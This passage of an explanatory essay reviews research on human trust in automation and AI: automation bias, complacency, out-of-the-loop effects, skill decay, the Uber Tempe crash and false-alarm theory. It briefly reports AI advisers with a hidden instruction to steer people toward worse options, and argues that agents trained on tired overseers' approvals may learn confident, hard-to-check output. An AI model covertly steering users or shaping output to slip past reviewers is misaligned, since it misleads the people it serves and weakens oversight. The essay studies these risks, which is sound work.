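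*Specificity* is how closely trust follows differences between the parts of a system and changes in the system over time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts some functions or modes more than others. A programmer might trust a coding agent to list branches but not to decide which ones colleagues still need. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls with the system's abilities. The Royal Majesty's officers had good reason to trust their GPS in general, but their trust lacked specificity, because they trusted it just as much in the one mode, and during the one voyage, in which it was wrong.

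### Why asking people about trust isn't enough

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people for a rating, but the rating is a poor guide to how often they will check. One reason is that trust is mostly a judgement about how often a system fails, whereas the right amount of checking in the formula also depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a fault does. If a fault would do a hundred times more harm in one person's job than in another's, the first person should check every 32 seconds and the second every 316 seconds, even if they trust the system equally.

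Even when the stakes are the same, many things besides trust can affect whether people rely on a machine. Lee and See point to workload, people's confidence in their own ability, and the effort of switching the automation on. An operator may trust a machine but not have time to engage it, or distrust it but let it run because they are too busy to do the job themselves. Someone who trusts an autopilot highly may still fly by hand if they trust themselves more.

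People also base their trust on the failures they noticed, which are a biased sample. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019), Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues had 96 people supervise automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Participants failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. So if two systems make equally many mistakes, the one with more misses and fewer false alarms will tend to seem better.

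*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability depend on how long they have used it and how noticeable its errors are. It separates calibration from sensitivity, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution. Someone who rates aids that are 70%, 85% and 95% reliable at 50%, 65% and 75% is sensitive to the differences but badly calibrated. Telling them that all such aids are more reliable than they think would improve their calibration, but it wouldn't help someone who gives all three the same score to tell them apart.

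Research on AI has inherited these difficulties, and many of its terms overlap. Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) reviewed work on appropriate trust, a field that also uses the terms warranted trust, justified trust and appropriate reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a conference paper, calls calibration a central challenge as AI agents enter work where people have little time and several sources to consider.

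A more direct approach is to measure what people do with the advice. Researchers often have people answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their mind. Accepting a wrong answer from the AI is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance, but overall accuracy can hide both. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One person accepts every answer and scores 90. Another rejects five of the ten wrong answers, but also five of the right ones, and also scores 90. Which mistakes each person makes matters a great deal if a wrong "yes" could kill a patient and a wrong "no" means a repeat test.

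These measures also need a benchmark, and an ideal user with the same information is a fairer one than perfection. Expecting people to reject every wrong answer is as unreasonable as expecting them to notice every fault, since they may have no way of telling that the answer is wrong. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a 2018 thesis from Flinders University in Australia, compared people using decision aids with such an ideal user. People judged better with an aid than without one, but they benefited much less than the ideal user would have. Whether the aid expressed its judgement through confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or words made little difference.

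The thesis also compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People made better judgements with the two more reliable aids, but wasted more of the help those aids offered. They came closest to ideal use with the least reliable aid, probably because even an ideal user gains little from a poor one.

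## Why do people follow a machine's wrong advice?

Acting on a machine's bad advice can lead a person to do something they would never have done alone, such as shutting down a working engine, whereas ignoring good advice leaves them no worse off than having no advice. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term *automation bias* for using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself.

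A pilot with a computer that monitors the engines could show this bias in two ways. If the right engine overheats, the computer doesn't report it, and the pilot doesn't notice the gauge, the pilot makes an *omission error*, which means failing to act because the system gave no warning. If the computer reports a fire in the left engine and the pilot shuts that engine down even though the gauges show it running normally, the pilot makes a *commission error*, which means acting on wrong advice although contrary evidence was available. The people in Parasuraman's experiments who missed what their computer missed made omission errors. Commission errors are harder to explain by inattention, because the person has read the advice and acted on it.

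### The same flights with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on this in 1999, and Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, describes it in full. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

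Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. Yet they did better overall:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events the aid got wrong or missed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
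| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Having the aid raised students' chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when the aid was right and lowered it by about 52 points when the aid failed. If those effects held at other failure rates, students would have done better without the aid once it failed on more than about one event in five. But this calculation treats all events as equally important, and in a real cockpit one wrong engine shutdown could outweigh many well-timed button presses.

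On average, the students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

### Partners, instructions and accountability

Adding a second person made little difference in another experiment in Skitka's report, in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people flying alone. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring, but also had a sheet of multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

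The experimenters also tried adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the display, and telling some participants that they must check each instruction against the gauges or map. Neither made a significant difference. Teaching participants about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them did help. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for people with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Perhaps seeing an instruction on the screen reminded them of the lesson, and they had no such reminder when an event was unannounced.

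*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. This is right if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the trained students still followed 43% of the machine's wrong instructions. But they made a third fewer commission errors, which is a useful gain from a short briefing.

The evidence on whether accountability reduces these errors is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that holding airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers only noticed this afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall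 performance. Professional pilots probably feel accountable already, so an experiment would add little to that feeling.

### Saving effort, deferring, and looking without seeing

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that people are saving effort. Reading an instruction is quicker than checking a gauge, and the instruction is usually right. Skitka tested this by removing the effort. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer indicated that one engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. They mostly went with the more reliable source and had no overall preference for the computer. Another 69 students responded similarly to a version about a car.

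Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors fail to look at the contrary evidence, rather than looking at it and dismissing it. Her scenarios are good evidence that people don't prefer a computer's advice when they are shown both sources together. They are weaker evidence about a busy cockpit, where the pilot isn't given two percentages to compare.

People may also follow wrong advice because they credit the machine with authority. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). The report of the 2000 accountability experiment also attributed commission errors partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement. Students can believe this while knowing that the aid makes mistakes, if they expect to make more themselves. However, students answered the 1999 questions after the flights, and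 someone who had followed the aid throughout might well say that it had been in charge.

People may also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues had people diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system with the help of an automated aid. Some of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to recognize the error. When Mosier's pilots explained their decisions, they tended to remember cues they would have expected but that had not been there. Such mistakes make human checks harder to audit, because a log can record that a person opened the evidence but not that they understood it.

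The explanations call for different remedies. Making the evidence quicker to check should help someone who is saving effort, but it will do little for someone who looks at the evidence and misses what it shows. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly argue that the term "over-reliance" misdescribes several different mechanisms and leads organisations to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all of them.

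Some apparent over-reliance may be sound reasoning. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a spot on a scan is cancer. Their software marks 90% of cancers and 30% of harmless spots, and it hasn't marked this one. The chance of cancer is then 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7), or about 3%. A radiologist who clears such patients will occasionally miss a cancer because the software did. An investigator might call this automation bias, although the radiologist weighed the evidence correctly. This reasoning doesn't justify the errors of Skitka's students, who knew that the gauges were always right.

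### A model with a feedback loop

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* presents an integrated model that treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention.

The model begins with a person's *complacency potential*, their tendency to check a particular system too little, which depends on their general attitudes and their experience with that system. This tendency, their workload and the system's properties, such as its reliability, affect how much attention they give to the information behind its output. They may not look at that information, or may look without taking it in. This usually does no harm because the output is right. But they make an omission error if the system misses something, or a commission error if they follow its wrong advice.

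The outcome then changes the person's complacency potential. Uneventful use raises it, an effect called learned carelessness, just as people look at a gauge less often after a run of successful checks. A failure that the person notices lowers it. Suppose an adviser is wrong once in 100 times and a person checks half of its advice. They will discover an error about once in 200 uses. If the other 199 uses lead them to check only a quarter of the advice, they will discover an error about once in 400 uses.

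This explains why both experts and novices show automation bias, since experts have usually used the machine more without problems, and why instructions to be careful wear off. But the model includes so many personal, situational and technical factors that it could fit almost any result, and it doesn't predict how many errors a given person will make. It was proposed as a framework for research, which seems the right way to use it.

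### Advice from AI

Medical studies show that AI can mislead specialists as well as students. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 45%.

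*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which wrong advice from ChatGPT misled doctors despite their training in AI. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the experimenters inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that these physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who had error-free suggestions. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower.

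Both studies compared bad advice with good advice, so part of each gap may come from the help that good advice gave. Measuring the harm also requires a group that gets no advice, which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) included in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The experimenters had chosen questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped, but people with the AI still declined far less often than people without it. Because the questions were selected this way, the experiments measure the effect of wrong advice, not how much harm AI does in ordinary use.

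People may not notice that an adviser is misleading them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, which raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 87% of people still called one version of the misleading adviser helpful, and 79% said the same of a version that also used known influence tactics.

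Coding agents do the work as well as recommending how to do it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. With only 20 participants, the study is better evidence of how people work with agents than of the size of the effect.

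Many expert decisions have no right answer, which makes deference harder to judge. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) reports a trial that Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran for Anthropic. Fifty specialists in causal analysis, which estimates the effect of a policy or treatment, used Claude Code to evaluate a programme for farms, then recommended whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

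Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent's separate preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

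None of these 86% were errors, since both options were defensible. An analyst with almost no preference between them loses little by following the agent, and may gain a great deal from working with it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. The danger is in treating the analyst's approval as a second opinion. If a hundred analysts use the same model and all reach the conclusion it favours, their agreement may amount to a single judgement.

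### People also reject good advice

Studies find that people ignore good advice from machines as well as follow wrong advice. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists had predictions from an AI tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of them. They often overrode the tool when its confidence was high and gave up their own better judgement when its confidence was low. The effects of this under-reliance and over-reliance roughly cancelled out, so on average the tool didn't improve their performance.

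Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with 50 physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians who could use a language model scored a median of 76% on written cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so the physicians who could use it would have done much better if they had copied its answers.

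*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

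Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern, using an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 12% of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27) and 5% of the birds (0.19 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which to believe could then score 88% on reviews and 95% on birds. People came close to this limit with birds, but with reviews they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, human checks are least reliable on tasks that people do poorly without the AI's help.

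The way researchers run experiments may partly explain this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those conditions, with an estimated difference in *g* of 0.34, though the evidence was tentative and no study had varied feedback experimentally. This result fits the integrated model, in which people adjust their trust only when they learn of failures. But many real jobs don't provide such feedback either. A recruiter, for example, rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

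Another option is to combine the person's and the machine's judgements instead of asking the person to choose between them. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than those from either alone, because the two made different mistakes. This gain depends on people reaching their own diagnosis before they see the machine's, since a doctor who simply adopts the AI's answer adds no new information.

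### Can a law require people to resist?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to override or stop the system, and to stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The requirement was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

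The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 asks for is a modest requirement, and the closest test of it is Skitka's training experiment. Students who had learned about the bias made a third fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biological features, Article 14 also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The failure of Skitka's pairs doesn't show that this rule will fail, because those students worked side by side and one of them had other work. But both reviewers will know that the machine has found a match, so they may well make the same mistake.

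Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compared what 41 policies expected of human overseers with the research on how people use algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. As a result, he argued, the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the employee who approved the output.

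A defender of oversight can reply that these experiments tested particular arrangements, and that better ones may work. The bird experiment shows that a person can add a lot to an AI, and researchers are testing ways to make doctors more careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of a prompt meant to make 72 physicians trained in AI match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. Green's own proposal allows for better arrangements, since agencies could use an algorithm after showing evidence that people can oversee it and submitting that evidence to public review.

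Green seems right about rules that only require a person to be present, and his critics seem right that the answer depends on the task and the design. An agency could test its reviewers by slipping known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch and how many correct outputs they reject. If they caught 40 out of 50, the agency could be fairly confident that they catch between about 67% and 89% of such errors. The agency would also have to be willing to act on a bad result. When people helped an AI spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they lowered its accuracy from 73% to 69%. A result like that would be a reason to remove the human check or give the person a different job.

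## What happens when a system asks too rarely?

If reviewing every output does little good, a designer can let the machine work alone and call a person only when it can't handle a case. This spares people most of the interruptions. But someone who is seldom needed may not be ready when called, and the case will usually be difficult, because the machine handles the easy ones itself.

### The ironies of automation

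The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits. She argued that designers automate a process partly because they consider its operator unreliable, yet they leave the operator all the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Watching an automated system doesn't maintain the skills needed to take over from it. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. They will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. When they have to take over, something has probably gone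 wrong already, so the task requires more skill than usual from an operator who is out of practice.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

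Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran a process by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in an emergency must act before they have had time to do this.

Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't include faults that nobody has thought of, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. If a fault can cause damage within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need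 the most investment in training.

### Out of the loop

People who no longer control a system directly are worse at taking it over, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) distinguishes several difficulties: operators may be slow to notice a problem, may not know how to bring the system back under control, and may have lost the manual skill to do it.

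In one case, a Boeing 747 gradually lost engine power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not realise anything was wrong until the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a failure like this, and recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously.

An alarm for low engine power would have helped this pilot notice the problem sooner. It would do less for a pilot who hears it but doesn't know what the aircraft has been doing for the last ten minutes, because that pilot also needs time and a good display. It would do nothing for a pilot who knows what to do but is out of practice at flying by hand. A designer who treats the out-of-the-loop problem only as a lack of attention will overlook the need for time, a good display and practice.

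In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the second of these difficulties, poor understanding, with a navigation task in which people made decisions with help from an expert system. When the system failed, people who had relied on it were slower to decide for themselves and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The loss was smaller when people had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working out the answer to passively taking in the system's. This matters for confirmation requests because a person who only approves a machine's decisions is also mostly taking in the machine's answers.

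### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared greater and lesser degrees of automation. The degree was greater if the machine did more of the work at a given stage, or if it took over later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions. They ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how well the degree of automation predicted each result. A correlation of +1 would mean that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one.

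| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help people while it worked and leave them worse off when it failed. The researchers compared this to taller trees falling further, and it became known as the *lumberjack effect*. The correlations show how consistently the results went in one direction, but give little information about how large the effects were.

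The trade-off seemed strongest in the six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also chose what to do. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, although only two of the six measured performance after a failure. If the pattern is real, approve buttons belong to the riskier group, because the machine has already chosen the action by the time the person sees it. In a lecture for NASA, Wickens said that designers can reduce the problem by making the automation's workings more visible.

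Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of computer support. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at handling failures, and it improved their situation awareness.

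Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the automation in this experiment had never failed. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. They also objected that the experiment measured situation awareness by asking which readings were important, and a well-trained operator might know that without knowing their values. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings suggested that they did feel further out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

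The objection about the valve seems decisive on what happens when automation stops working, because an experiment in which it keeps working can't show that. But the experiment does show that more automation need not make experts worse at handling faults in the plant, which are the faults they mostly face. Jamieson and Skraaning are also right that designers have little evidence from experts doing realistic work. Experts may learn where their automation is weak, whereas failures in laboratory tasks usually come at random, so participants have no pattern to learn.

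Even if the lumberjack effect holds everywhere, more reliable automation can still be safer. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum", in which people become less able to take over as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its operator recovers from 90 of the failures, leaving ten accidents. A better version fails ten times a year, but its operator is out of practice and recovers from only half, leaving five accidents. A company that plans on the operator still recovering from 90% of failures will expect one accident a year and have five.

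### Taking back the wheel

Some automated cars call on the driver at short notice. Engineers distinguish partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, from conditional automation, in which the driver may do something else but must take over when the car prompts them to.

In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from automated driving. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for particular conditions ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had taken over before.

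These times end at the driver's first action, such as touching the brake or turning the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 40. With ten seconds' warning, a driver may therefore have their hands back on the wheel in time but not yet be fully in control.

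Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which people using automated driving recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, yet overestimated how aware and ready they were. According to Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, findings on partial automation are mixed, though some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on.

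On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator at the wheel to step in if necessary. The NTSB, which had also investigated the Royal Majesty, published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then at various times as an unknown object or a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting in such cases, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone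 to respond.

The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and managers rarely looked at the camera footage of the operators.

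### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what happened. She compared this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it instead of the people inside. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots lost control after the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic.

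The legal consequences in Tempe fit this description. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The operator, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The operator was partly responsible, though. Watching the road was the whole job, and someone doing it could probably have saved Herzberg's life. Whether the blame was fairly divided depends on what Uber could reasonably expect of a person sitting alone for hours in a car that nearly always drove itself. Researchers already knew that people are poor at monitoring reliable machines, so Uber had good reason to check that its lone operator was paying attention. Elish's idea is most useful before an accident. If a designer can't explain how an ordinary person would notice a failure and prevent the harm in the time available, the person is there to take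 the blame.

### Do people lose the skills they need?

Bainbridge claimed that unused skills fade, but some last much longer than others. Inside Science reports on a study led by Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Casner distinguished the hand-eye skills used to work the controls, which tend to last once learned well, from the cognitive skills used to diagnose problems and track the aircraft's position. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

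This only partly supports Bainbridge, who feared that both kinds of skill would decline. It also suggests that manual flying practice would not be enough, since pilots can fly by hand while a computer still does the navigation.

The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of six percentage points is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

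If AI caused the fall, it made these doctors about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma when they worked without it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could have contributed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI prompting them and searched less carefully when it was off. If so, a reminder or a few weeks without it might restore their performance. A study that followed the doctors after taking the AI away would help to show whether they had lost skill or were only searching less carefully.

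Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to software agents. They argue that overseeing an agent requires knowledge of the task, independent judgement and an understanding of what the agent is doing. People build and maintain these abilities by doing the work that they hand over to the agent. They conclude that overseeing agents therefore weakens people's ability to oversee them, and that beginners may never acquire the abilities they need.

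They also describe how this could affect the agents. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems, but a tired or inexpert overseer may approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, later versions of the agent may learn to produce more output like this, which would make careful oversight even harder.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan that is already under way. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Their evidence for lasting harm is also indirect. It includes people's own accounts of losing focus and an early study of brain activity during essay writing,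 neither of which measures whether experienced users catch fewer of an agent's mistakes. The feedback loop is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility.

Their slogan also conflates two activities that may have different effects. A programmer who lets an agent write all the code and skims the result gets little practice. One who reads the code closely, works out why it fails and sometimes rewrites it may get a lot, and also oversees the agent much more thoroughly. Delegation probably erodes the skill, while careful oversight may slow the loss. Most programmers who supervise agents today learned to write code by hand, so, like the operators Bainbridge described in the first automated plants, they may make the arrangement look safer than it will be when their successors take over.

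## Why do frequent false alarms make people ignore true ones?

The Uber car in Tempe waited a second before reacting because its designers did not want it to brake for false alarms. Most designers of warning systems make the opposite choice and accept many false alarms to avoid missing one danger. People who receive the warnings then learn that most are false. *Signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, describes the choice between false alarms and missed dangers. It also explains why false alarms tend to outnumber true ones when the danger is rare.

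### A detector and its threshold

A smoke detector measures particles in the air and sounds when they pass a set level, its *threshold*. Fires usually produce more smoke than toast does, but a small fire and badly burnt toast can give the same reading. If there is a fire, the detector either sounds (a *hit*) or stays silent (a *miss*). If there is no fire, it either sounds (a *false alarm*) or stays silent (a *correct rejection*).

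Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, the designer needs a better sensor. The theory measures the sensor's quality separately from the threshold. In its simplest version, readings from safe and dangerous cases form two bell curves of the same width, and the sensor's quality is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, called *d′* ("d-prime").

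Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangers and wrongly flags 1% of safe cases. Its d′ is about 4.65, which is excellent. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 cases include 100 dangerous ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 warnings, or about 9%, are correct.

This share is the *positive predictive value*. If p is the base rate, H the share of dangers that the detector catches and F the share of safe cases that it flags, then

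positive predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

A detector that is right in half its warnings when one case in 100 is dangerous would be right in only about 1% of them if one case in 10,000 were dangerous. Testing a detector on frequent, staged dangers can therefore make it look much more trustworthy than it will seem to its users. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that are correct. In an extreme case reported in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 alerts of imminent conflicts between aircraft in West African airspace over 11 months and judged 313 of them false.

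### Where should the threshold be?

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much each error costs. For any reading, the *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely that reading is in a dangerous case than in a safe one. A warning is worth giving if the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. If correct responses cost nothing, this is true when

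likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

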